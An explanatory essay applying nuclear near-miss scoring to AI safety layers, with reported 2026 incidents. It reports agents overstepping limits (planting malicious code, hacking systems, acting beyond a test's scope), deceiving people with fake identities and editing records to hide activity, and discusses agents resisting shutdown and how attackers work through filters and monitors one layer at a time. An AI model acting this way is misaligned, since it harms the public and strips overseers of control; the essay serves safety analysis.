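A monitor that missed more than one command in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without a miss less than 5% of the time. For any large test without failures, three divided by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Kaur calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at the same confidence level. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), establishing a limit of one failure in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure.

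Clean records are much less useful for distinguishing between two low rates. Kaur compares harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, using a test of 520 prompts. A clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps to decide between them.

The bound of 0.001 also requires the trials to be independent and representative, and both conditions can easily fail.

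Testers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of ideas. If the 3,000 commands are 30 rewordings each of 100 attacks, and the monitor catches either all versions of an attack or none, the company has effectively run only 100 trials. The upper bound is then about 0.03, 30 times higher. Kaplan avoids this mistake by writing each main test question in six versions and treating the six as one unit in the statistics.

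Trials can also become dependent if the model recognises that it is being tested. Kaur considers a model that infers this and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. All its answers then reflect that one decision, so thousands of answers without a failure may give little more information than a few.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves what a clean record implies about an agent that makes many attempts at a dangerous task. The proof assumes that the test is representative, in the sense that the agent's chance of success at each step in real use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. The paper states that the test doesn't check this assumption. No number of clean trials from the same test would check it.

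A limit on the agent's average chance of success isn't enough. A hidden condition, such as a particular software version, could let the agent succeed at every step, just as a shared cause can make layers fail together.

### Inputs chosen because they work

Suppose a filter always misses the same one in a thousand inputs and blocks the rest. A random input gets through with probability 0.001, but an attacker who reuses an input that got through yesterday will succeed every time. The filter has no single failure probability until someone specifies how the inputs are chosen.

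Suppose one of these inputs gets past the filter and the monitor stops it. With the original miss rates and independent layers, the near miss scores 0.02, as before. This score is the same whether the input arrived by chance or an attacker selected it, because the failure memory rule already treats the filter's failure as certain. The difference lies in what happens next:

| | New random inputs | Same weakness used again |
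|---|---|---|
| Score of the near miss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of harm on the next attempt | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| Chance of harm over the next 50 attempts | 0.001 | 0.64 |

The right-hand column assumes that the attacker keeps the part of the input that defeats the filter and varies the rest to try to defeat the monitor and the reviewer. The filter gives no protection against this attacker, so the company should score a repeatable near miss both as an event and as a degraded condition that lasts until it fixes the filter. If it records only the event, a weakness that anyone can reuse gets the same score as a one-time chance failure.

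Attackers can also work through the layers one at a time. With the original miss rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, an attacker who has to start again after every failure needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped each attempt, and can reuse whatever got past the earlier layers, needs an average of 20 + 10 + 5, or 35 attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find a similar effect when an agent attempts dangerous tasks. They consider a task with four steps and a clean record of ten tests at each step. At 97.5% confidence, this record supports a 1% limit on the agent's chance of completing the task over as many as 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but over only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress. A company can reduce the advantage the agent gains from keeping its progress by not telling it which layer blocked a command.

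Random variation in a learned model's answers doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran the same prompts through a small model repeatedly and found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt, and found that a single answer would misclassify about 7.5% of prompts. So a filter that blocks a command once in a test may let the same command through later, and an attacker can keep trying.

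### One flaw in every copy

Copies of a learned model have identical parameters, so a weakness in one is present in all of them from the day the supplier releases that version. Pumps differ in this respect, because one may be sound even when the pump next to it has a crack.

This makes the NRC's rules for exposure time hard to apply. Under those rules, exposure time runs from the last time the equipment worked until the failure. If a filter blocked another command a minute before it missed this one, the exposure time would be one minute. But the earlier success involved a different input, so it doesn't show that the weakness was absent. For a flaw in the model, the exposure time should run from the day the company installed that version until the day it removes the flaw or blocks that type of input by other means.

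The number of demands also depends on how many copies of the filter are in use. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same filter for 90 days, and each has an agent that makes 0.05 unauthorised attempts a day. One attempt in 1,000 uses a command that the filter always misses, and the other two layers together miss 2% of what reaches them.

| | One company | All 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised attempts in 90 days | 4.5 | 4,500 |
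| Attempts that use the flaw | 0.0045 | 4.5 |
| Expected successful actions through the flaw | 0.00009 | 0.09 |

Each company alone would see a negligible risk, but the chance that at least one of them suffers harm through the flaw is about 9%. The supplier is the only party likely to see the whole risk, so it should calculate a combined score for all its customers.

Even that calculation assumes that the attempts are unrelated to the flaw. If attackers learn about the flaw and plant instructions that make every agent use it, ten days of attempts at the same rate would produce 500 attempts that use the flaw and about ten successful actions. Without any attacker, the agents may still arrive at the same command because they have similar tasks and may be copies of one model.

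### The dispute over software in nuclear risk models

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about whether ordinary software has a failure probability. Skeptics point out that software doesn't wear out, and that a program that gives the wrong answer to an input will normally give the same wrong answer the next time. Those who accept failure probabilities reply that the inputs vary unpredictably, so failures occur unpredictably too.

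Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions on software reliability. The "statistical" position requires realistic testing or operating experience to support any reliability claim. The "perfectionist" position requires convincing evidence that the software contains no defects. The perfectionist position is reasonable for small programs that engineers can check completely, because a program without defects will never fail. But nobody can show that a learned filter has no defects, because it will always misclassify some inputs.

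The statistical position also has limits. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) finds that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond what the state of the art can achieve. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

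A National Academies committee on digital systems in nuclear plants acknowledged the disagreement over whether software fails randomly, but agreed that analysts could use a software failure probability in a risk model to find out how much the digital system matters compared with everything else. It concluded that including an uncertain number was better than leaving software failures out. Leaving them out treats their probability as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

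Researchers proposed asking experts to estimate defects in software and converting those estimates into failure rates, but an NRC advisory subcommittee doubted that they could correct for the experts' biases or do the conversion reliably. The subcommittee also heard about an alternative, in which researchers took accident scenarios from a risk assessment of a test reactor in Idaho and used them as inputs to test the reactor's control software. This method deals directly with the problem of finding test inputs that represent real demands on the software, because the risk model defines the situations in which the software has to work.

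The dispute continues. Azarm and Khericha (2020) told the NRC in *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches* that data on common-cause failures in digital systems were limited or missing, and that the agency's guidance was not detailed enough for consistent reviews.

AI companies can borrow the Idaho method by building test commands from the scenarios in their own event trees. But they face a harder problem than nuclear engineers do, because a reactor's control software stays the same between approved changes and physics limits the temperatures and pressures it can receive. Those inputs also aren't chosen to exploit errors in the program.

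### Probability as a degree of belief

One reply to all these objections is that a probability needn't be a stable frequency. An analyst who has never tested a monitor can still be 90% confident that it will stop a particular command, and can enter 0.1 as its failure probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that much of the uncertainty about software comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement will remain important.

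I think this reply succeeds in showing that a score is possible.

 The cost is that the same number can describe very different situations.

Suppose one analyst knows from many tests that a monitor misses a certain type of command 10% of the time, at random. Another has no test results, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the monitor has a flaw and misses every such command, and a 90% chance that it misses none. Both enter a failure probability of 0.1 and get the same near-miss score. But over 20 such commands, the chance of at least one miss is 88% for the first analyst and still 10% for the second. After seeing one miss, the first analyst would keep the estimate at 10%, while the second would raise it to 100%.

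Scores based on belief are also harder to compare. The NRC can rank events at different plants because its analysts use standardised models and industry-average failure data. If two AI companies have identical monitors, but one enters a failure probability of 0.1 and the other enters 0.4, their scores for the same event differ by a factor of four. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts. A company that has to report its scores to a regulator also has a reason to prefer the lower number.

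Comparisons within one company are more reliable if it uses the same estimates throughout and recalculates old scores when it changes them. Outsiders could interpret a score only if the company published the version and settings of each layer, the date and contents of the tests, and which failure probabilities came from judgement alone.

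## How much credit should a recovery get?

The score of a near miss depends on what stopped the harm as well as what failed. Suppose the invented company's agent starts copying the customer database to an outside account, and both the filter and the monitor miss the command. The data could still stay inside the company for very different reasons.

| What stopped the copy | Type | Chance that it would have failed (invented) | Score |
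|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer rejected the command | A safety layer working as designed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The reviewer approved it, but an engineer looking into a slow network noticed the traffic and revoked the agent's password | An improvised recovery | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The reviewer approved it and nobody noticed, but the outside account had run out of space | Luck | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The engineer's rescue gets little credit because it needed a coincidence. If there is a one-in-five chance that someone is examining the network while the copy is running, and an even chance that this person understands the problem and acts in time, the rescue works one time in ten. Recoveries often depend partly on luck, so the analyst should estimate the chance that someone is in a position to help separately from the chance that they succeed.

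The company could turn this recovery into a safety layer by installing a traffic alarm, deciding who responds to it and rehearsing the response. Later events would then get more credit for it. The old event should keep its score of 0.9, because the alarm didn't exist on that day.

If the analyst treated the recovery as certain, all three scores would be zero. The failure memory rule prevents this for recoveries, as it does for equipment. The NRC tells its analysts to account for any difficulties and errors during the actual recovery, but to assume that it could have failed.

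Records of near misses also make recoveries look more reliable than they are. Suppose ten events get past every safety layer, and improvised recoveries stop eight of them from becoming accidents. In the near-miss file, recovery worked eight times out of eight, because the two failures are in the accident file. To estimate the success rate, the company has to count both files.

### The NRC's conditions for credit

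The NRC distinguishes recovery from repair. In a recovery, the crew restores a lost function by other means, such as turning a valve with a hand wheel when its motor fails. In a repair, the crew fixes the part that broke. Suppose the company's filter crashes. Blocking the agent's traffic at the firewall would be a recovery, and restarting the filter would be a repair.

Standard plant models leave out most repairs. The core would usually be damaged before the crew finished, the emergency procedures send operators to alternative equipment first, and spare parts may not be at hand. An analyst scoring a real event can add a repair, because by then the cause of the failure is known. But the recovery or repair has to meet a list of conditions, which carry over to an AI company fairly directly:

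| Condition | At a reactor | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can the crew find the fault and restore cooling before the core is damaged? | Can someone stop the agent before the harm is complete? |
| Cues | Will clear alarms reach the crew early enough? | Does anything alert a person while the agent is still acting? |
| Access | Could heat, flooding, radiation or a storm keep the crew away? | Can the engineer still log in if the agent has overloaded the servers or changed the passwords? |
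| Procedures | Do written instructions cover the action? | Does a written plan say who may halt the agent, and how? |
| Training | Has the crew practised it well and often enough? | Has anyone on this shift done it before? |
| Equipment and staff | Are the tools, parts, power and people available, given everything else that has failed? | Does the halt command work if the monitor's server is down? |

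In general, a recovery that fails any of these conditions gets no credit. The NRC allows exceptions, such as for a simple task that any skilled worker could do without instructions, but the analyst has to justify them in writing.

Crediting several recoveries in the same accident sequence requires meeting stricter conditions. If two diesel generators fail, the staff will probably concentrate on the one that is easier to fix, so the analyst credits the repair of only one. A second recovery attempt starts later, with fewer people free, so it should get a higher failure probability than the first. Several portable pumps count as one recovery if they all need the same hose and there is no spare. Likewise, an AI company with four ways to halt an agent should check whether all four depend on the same login server.

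Restored equipment can fail again. In the NRC's example of a pump that fails to start, the probability that operators fail to repair it is 0.1, and the probability that the repaired pump fails to restart is 0.002. The pump therefore stays out of action with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.998, or about 0.102. The second failure adds little to the total here, but it would add far more if the company restarted a filter that misses half of the commands it is about to receive.

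An analyst who credits a recovery when scoring a degraded condition usually has to credit it in the baseline too. If portable pumps would help with or without the fault, crediting them only in the calculation with the fault makes the fault look less serious than it was.

### Catawba, 1996

On 6 February 1996, an electrical fault disconnected the second reactor at the Catawba plant in South Carolina from the grid. According to the NRC list of significant precursors, both emergency diesel generators started, but the breaker that should have connected generator B to its half of the emergency power system failed to close. Operators closed it after 2 hours and 25 minutes. The event scored 2×10⁻³, or one in 500.

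Other NRC documents describe the failure differently. *Information Notice No. 95-04, Supplement 1* (1996) states that generator B was already out of service for maintenance on its battery charger, and that the plant restored it within three hours. *Loss of Offsite Power* (1996), an early, unverified notification, also reports that the generator was out for maintenance. The difference affects the score because a failed breaker raises the chance of a shared fault in the other generator's breaker far more than maintenance on a battery charger does.

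On either account, the crew got generator B back in under three hours. This doesn't show that they always would, or that they couldn't have done it faster. Generator A was working, so the plant still had emergency power. The score measures an accident in which generator A fails too, when the crew would have been under much more pressure.

The NRC has analysts consider more than the elapsed time when they assess a recovery. Analysts ask whether the crew was under time pressure and what difficulties it met. They also ask when the staff first realised that the problem could be fixed, since the staff may have delayed the fix because other equipment was working. An analyst who assumes a faster recovery than the one that occurred must give a reason.

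The credit also depends on the accident sequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the core would survive for two hours without any power. If generator A had failed at the start, a recovery after 2 hours and 25 minutes would have come 25 minutes too late. If it had failed after five hours, generator B would already have been running. Suppose also that the industry has records of 100 similar failures, with the time each one took to fix:

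| Time available | Failures fixed within that time | Probability of non-recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 0.6 |
| 2 hours | 70 | 0.3 |
| 4 hours | 90 | 0.1 |

The same broken breaker gets a factor of 0.6 in a fast accident and 0.1 in a slow one. Catawba would add one entry to this record.

Closing the breaker was one of several recoveries at Catawba. Operators also brought in power from the neighbouring reactor and staffed a separate backup facility for shutting the plant down safely. The link to the neighbouring reactor was particularly important because the two main transformers took 1.5 and 4.5 days to restore, and the diesel generators would otherwise have had to run for much longer. In the October notice, the NRC put the probability of core damage above 10⁻⁴ and warned that it could exceed 10⁻³ at a plant with neither the link nor the backup facility. Catawba had both, yet its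 score on the list is 2×10⁻³, so the NRC's assessments seem inconsistent.

### Where non-recovery probabilities come from

Records like the invented one above exist for a few common problems, such as losses of grid power and breakdowns of diesel generators. They are useful only if they include the times of both the failure and the recovery. For most other recoveries, analysts use a human reliability method to estimate how likely people are to fail.

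NRC analysts often use SPAR-H, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues set out in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005). It splits a task into diagnosis, which is working out what is wrong and what to do, and action, which is doing it. Each part starts with a standard error probability. SPAR-H covers eight influences: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst multiplies the standard probability by a factor for each one that clearly affects performance. If a task involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst adds their probabilities.

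The standard probability for an action is 0.001. Suppose an engineer has to revoke the agent's password under stress and with poor instructions, and the factors for these two influences multiply to 100. The error probability is then 0.1. With larger factors the product can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, so analysts switch to another formula when it gets close:

Error probability = N × F ÷ (N × (F − 1) + 1)

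Here N is the standard probability and F is the product of the factors. When F is 2,000, multiplying N by F would give 2, but the formula gives about 0.67.

Analysts can easily count the same problem twice. For example, poor instructions make a task more complex, but the analyst should adjust only the factor for procedures, because the instructions cause the complexity.

Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe a newer NRC method. It looks at five things people have to do: detect the problem, understand it, decide, act and coordinate with other teams. The analyst estimates how likely an error is in any of them, and separately how likely the task is to take longer than the time available:

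P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(error)) × (1 − P(too slow))

Suppose the engineer makes an error 5% of the time, and otherwise needs between 2 and 12 minutes to cut off the agent, with every duration in that range equally likely. If the copy takes ten minutes, the engineer is too slow 20% of the time, and the recovery fails with a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.24. If a faster agent finishes in four minutes, the same engineer is too slow 80% of the time, and the probability of failure rises to 0.81. IDHEAS-ECA suits AI systems better because it has a separate term for time, and an AI system's speed can change with every new version.

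Neither method can justify very low error probabilities. The NRC recommends a minimum of one in 100,000 for a single human failure and expects most failures in responding to an accident to have probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in ten. More time doesn't always help, because an early mistake can keep people from ever taking the right action, even when they have many hours, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

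Those figures are for trained crews following emergency procedures. A reviewer who approves hundreds of mostly harmless commands in a shift has a very different job, so the company has to measure its own reviewers. The company's 20% miss rate is already above the usual nuclear range.

### When the reviewer relies on the monitor

Even a well-measured miss rate is wrong if one failure makes the next more likely. The standard formulas for this come from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, who called their method the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. They give the chance that a person fails at a task after the previous task has failed. If the chance would be k without any dependence, then:

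- Zero dependence: k
- Low dependence: (1 + 19k) ÷ 20
- Moderate dependence: (1 + 6k) ÷ 7
- High dependence: (1 + k) ÷ 2
- Complete dependence: 1

Swain and Guttmann wrote these for successive human tasks, so applying them to a reviewer who follows a monitor is an analogy. The analogy is reasonable if the reviewer sees the monitor's risk rating beside each command and trusts it. With k at 0.2, the company's scores change as follows, keeping the filter and the monitor independent of each other:

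| What happened | Zero | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the attempt | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| The filter missed it and the monitor stopped it | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| The filter and the monitor missed it and the reviewer stopped it | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.6 |

At high dependence, all three scores triple. The bottom score triples because the reviewer, who caught the command, would have missed it more often than not. The other two triple because harm would still have required the monitor to fail and then the reviewer. The expected interval between successful unauthorised actions also falls from about 55 years to about 18. If the monitor misses half of what the filter misses, the interval falls to less than four years.

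In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the weights in these formulas and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used the weights unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park combine the formulas into one:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

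Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 5% at the low level, about 14% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for two monitors that make similar mistakes, with a in place of the error consistency.

They then estimated a from an experiment in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of tasks, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, far above the standard 5% for low dependence. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and one of the two estimates of 100% depends on a single student who failed both tasks. Students also failed both tasks at least once in every pair, so these pairs can't show how often tasks are independent.

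Dependence tended to be weaker when the two tasks used different parts of the screen. If that holds for reviewers, separating the monitor's rating from the command on the screen might help. But Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary, and their model explains only about a third of the variation in dependence.

The company can measure the dependence directly by testing reviewers on commands that the monitor missed, with the monitor's ratings visible. If the reviewers approve 30 of 50 such commands, their miss rate after a monitor failure is 0.6, and the company can use that number without choosing a dependence level.

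### What makes one failure lead to another

*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) argues that dependence between larger human tasks comes from a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one task to the next. An operator who misunderstands the situation is probably more likely to get the next task wrong, while one who presses the wrong button but understands what is happening is not.

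The same distinction applies to the monitor. If its server crashes and the reviewer sees no rating, the reviewer knows that something is missing and may look more carefully, so this failure calls for little or no dependence. If the monitor instead rates a dangerous command "low risk", the reviewer starts with a false idea of the risk, which calls for strong dependence.

New information can remove the dependence if it is strong enough to change the person's mind. Whaley and Kelly give the example of a shut-down reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of cooling water through a stuck valve. The operators noticed and stopped the leak within 17 minutes. In the accident sequence that contributed most to the score, they miss the leak, and the water level falls until the pumps start to fail and set off alarms. The alarms would make the problem obvious, so Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence between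 missing the leak and then failing to add water.

A second person isn't enough to correct a mistaken belief. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stayed open for a long time even though new signs of trouble appeared and different staff arrived. Whaley and Kelly warn that a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief across crews and shifts.

SPAR-H also has a rule for people who check each other's work. It assumes at least moderate dependence for the third error in a row and at least high dependence for the fourth. Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, especially if the two know and trust each other. A reviewer who reads the monitor's rating before looking at the command is in a similar position. Until the company has tested its reviewers, moderate dependence and a score of 0.31 are a sensible starting point for an attempt that got past both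 the filter and the monitor.

The NRC generally expects analysts to find a specific reason before assuming dependence between larger tasks. The reasons it lists include missing or misleading feedback, hidden symptoms, heavy workload, and a situation that closely resembles a familiar one. All of these can easily apply to a reviewer who has just approved 99 harmless commands and is looking at the hundredth.

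### Recovering from an agent's actions

An AI agent makes several of the NRC's conditions harder to meet.

Time is the most obvious problem. A cooling system that runs for a while before it fails can give the crew extra time, because the reactor produces less and less heat after shutdown. At one type of plant, a pump that fails after two hours instead of immediately can double the time before the core is uncovered. An agent that has already been working for two hours gives the company no extra time, and may have used those hours to prepare the rest of its task.

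The time available for recovery also ends when the harm becomes irreversible, which may be long before anyone sees the damage. If an agent deletes a database, the company can restore it as long as it has a good backup. If the agent publishes the database, taking it down won't retrieve the copies other people have made. A recovery an hour later therefore deserves substantial credit for the deletion but hardly any for the leak, even though the two commands may look equally serious to the reviewer.

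Recovery can't start until someone notices the problem. At Catawba, the loss of power was obvious at once. In the 2026 case of access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, the access took place in June, discovery came in August and notification in September. At least 32 days (30 June to 1 August) passed before a recovery could begin, and anyone who depended on the notification had to wait at least 63. If the end state is the access itself, a recovery in August gets no credit. If the end state is later misuse of information from the portal, the recovery could get some credit, but only for preventing misuse that would have happened after the discovery.

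An alert can also be misleading if it comes from the system under review. Many reviewers don't have time to read every command, so they read a summary. If the agent writes that summary, whatever made it attempt the unauthorised action may also make it describe the action as routine. Such a summary is a false cue, and the analyst shouldn't treat it as meeting the NRC's condition. A better cue is a log that the operating system writes and the agent can't edit, or a plain display of where the data is going, which alerted the engineer in the first invented case.

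Staffing becomes a problem when many copies of an agent act at once. Suppose an engineer needs three minutes to stop one copy, and each copy needs ten minutes to do its damage. The engineer can stop a single copy in time, but if 20 copies start together, the engineer stops three and the other 17 finish. An analyst who took the recovery rate from events with one agent would give recovery far too much credit. A single command that halts every copy would solve this, provided it works and someone has the authority to use it on systems that customers depend on.

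The NRC's list has no condition for a machine that works against the repair crew, because a stuck valve doesn't resist repair. An agent might create a second password before the engineer revokes the first, or start another copy of itself on a different server. It could do this without any wish to survive, if it treats a revoked password as an obstacle to finishing its task.

Ordinary drills don't measure how often a recovery fails when the agent resists, because the agent in a drill usually stops when told to. Suppose a recovery fails 20% of the time against an agent that doesn't resist and 90% of the time against one that does. If the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of resistance, the overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.27. If the event already includes evidence of resistance, such as a second password, the analyst should use a number much closer to 0.9. The company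 can estimate the failure rate under resistance by instructing an agent to resist during a drill, although an agent that resists unprompted might use other methods.

### What software makes easier

In other ways, software is much easier to recover than a reactor. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so the crew has to keep cooling it. An agent does nothing more once the company has halted every copy of it and cancelled anything it scheduled. An automatic rule can halt it in less than a second, and nobody has to enter a flooded room or find a spare part.

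A company can also add time for recovery, which a reactor crew mostly can't. It could hold every transfer of customer data for an hour before sending it, or keep deleted files for 30 days. In the IDHEAS-ECA example, a one-hour hold would give the engineer more than enough time. The recovery would then fail only through error, and its probability of failure would drop from 0.81 to 0.05. This assumes that an alarm goes off during the hour. Otherwise the hold only delays the harm. Holds also slow down legitimate work, so companies will probably want to limit them to actions that they can't undo.

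Rolling back to an earlier state deserves credit only for the harms it reverses. It can restore files, settings and an older version of a model, but it can't withdraw an email or undo the leak of a secret to a competitor. The backup may also contain the fault if the agent changed something weeks before anyone noticed. The company should test whether it can restore the system from its backups and count a failed test against the recovery, just as the NRC counts a pump that doesn't restart.

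Being able to replay an event may be the greatest advantage in scoring AI near misses. The NRC can't rerun the Catawba event with a different crew. But if an AI company has saved the model version, its settings and the state of the servers, it can rebuild the event in an isolated copy of the system and show the same command to other reviewers. Suppose ten out of 50 reviewers who haven't heard about the event approve the command. The estimated failure probability is then 0.2, with a 95% range of roughly 0.10 to 0.34, which is a much better basis for a score than the one success on the day.

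The replay has to include whatever misled or distracted the reviewer, such as the monitor's rating and the long run of harmless commands beforehand. Reviewers who suspect a test will be more careful than usual. The company may also find it hard to recreate an improvised rescue like the engineer's, because nobody knows how often an engineer would happen to be looking at the network.

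## How would recorded AI near misses score?

An analyst scoring a real event needs a failure probability for each layer that held and for each layer behind it. The invented company had test results for all its layers. In real AI near misses, outsiders can often tell which layers failed, but they rarely have any of these probabilities.

Four cases from 2026 illustrate the problem. In an automated test, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. An agent that the UK government was testing tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

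To make the near misses comparable, each tree starts after the AI system has gone wrong, so its training has failed before the first fork. As before, a layer that failed, was missing or was switched off gets a failure probability of 1, and every other layer keeps its usual failure probability.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anderson reports in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* that one page was on a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form as though it might know something about a case, and the site marked the tip as spam.

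The initiating event is the model's attempt to submit the form. The end state is that a detective receives the false tip.

| Layer | What happened | Probability to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Checks within Anthropic's test | Let the submission through | 1 |
| The police site's spam filter | Held | Unknown |
| Human review of tips | Faced no demand | Unknown |

The score is the product of the two unknowns:

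P(detective receives the tip) = P(spam filter misses it) × P(reviewer passes it on, given that the filter missed it)

Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that, according to police, a person reviews every tip, so an automated submission can't bypass this safeguard. But this event didn't test the reviewers, and they may be a weak layer against a believable lie. They look for tips that could help solve a murder, and they can't tell from a form whether a stranger knows something. If they forward nine out of ten believable tips, human review lowers the score by only a tenth.

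The spam filter's miss rate depends on why it caught this tip. If it reacted to something most automated submissions share, it would probably catch nearly all of them. If it reacted to the wording, a different made-up tip might have got through.

Without these two numbers, any score range would be a guess. But this is probably the easiest of the four cases to score properly, because the police could recreate the event. They could submit 100 false tips with different wording to a copy of the site, then mix the ones that get through with real tips and show the mixed set to reviewers.

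Anthropic's later correction would deserve little credit as a recovery, because a detective could have wasted weeks on the false tip before the company told the police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

Anthropic stopped the automated test when it found the problem and added another check for future tests. If the test had been running since July, the missing check was also a degraded condition that lasted at least 72 days. Anderson mentions another case from Anthropic's report, in which a model submitted forms to a different government website when it should have stopped first. A score for the Philadelphia tip alone leaves out the risk from every other form the test could have sent.

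### The malicious code at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

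In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The initiating event is the agent's attempt to plant the code, and the end state would be the project accepting it.

| Layer | What happened | Probability to enter |
|---|---|---|
| The model developer's cyber filters | AISI had switched them off for the test | 1 |
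| Limits on internet access | AISI had left access open | 1 |
| AISI's monitoring | Raised the alarm after the agent had proposed the code | 1 |
| The maintainer's review | Held | Unknown |

The score is therefore the chance that a maintainer would approve such a proposal. A single refusal is very weak evidence of that chance. The calculation used earlier for clean test records gives an upper limit of 0.95 at 95% confidence, because a maintainer who approved 95% of such proposals would still refuse one in 20. For a lower limit, an analyst could use the NRC's recommended minimum of one in 100,000 for a single human failure. The resulting range, 0.00001 to 0.95, is too wide to rank this case against any other.

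AISI judges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. That suggests the upper part of the range, though AISI doesn't give a number.

The maintainer's ordinary error rate is the wrong number to use here because the agent endorsed its own code under fake identities, and a reviewer may be less careful when other users appear to have endorsed the code. AISI could estimate the right rate by showing the proposal and its endorsements to other maintainers who have agreed to take part in a study of code review.

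The agent was also persistent. After someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. If a maintainer wrongly approves one such proposal in ten, and the agent makes five independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. AISI's monitoring was too late to stop the first proposal, but AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm, preventing further tries. An analyst should therefore count the monitoring as failed for the first try but credit it with limiting how many could follow.

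The maintainer's refusal also blocked only one route to a worse end state, in which malicious code runs on an outsider's computer. The agent sent files directly to real people as well. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Suppose a maintainer approves the code 10% of the time, half of the approved code then gets past the users' own defences, and a person who receives a file directly runs it carelessly 20% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

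1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24

With these invented numbers, most of the risk comes from the files, even though the proposal was the more elaborate attack.

### Ten runs out of 122

It would be easy to turn AISI's results into a failure rate of 8%, but that figure mixes models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
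| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% range for Mythos 5 would be roughly 10% to 36%. They weren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The 19 actions are even less suitable as a count, because AISI says most of them came from one agent's sustained effort. They amount to only a few initiating events under the rule that a run of tries at the same goal counts as one.

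None of these shares affects the near-miss score, which takes the attempt as given. They would help forecast how often the same test would produce such attempts, but they can't show how often a model would make them when working for ordinary customers. AISI had switched off the filters that customers' versions normally have. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the challenge's intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people.

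These conditions may not fully explain the agent's behavior, because in some runs it went beyond its scope even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent thought it was acting in a fictional scenario. If it did think so, the same model might behave better when it knows that the people are real. This uncertainty affects a forecast for deployment much more than it affects the score, because malicious code does the same damage whatever the agent believed when writing it.

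Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI. So the behaviour wasn't confined to AISI's setup, although both organisations were running cybersecurity tests.

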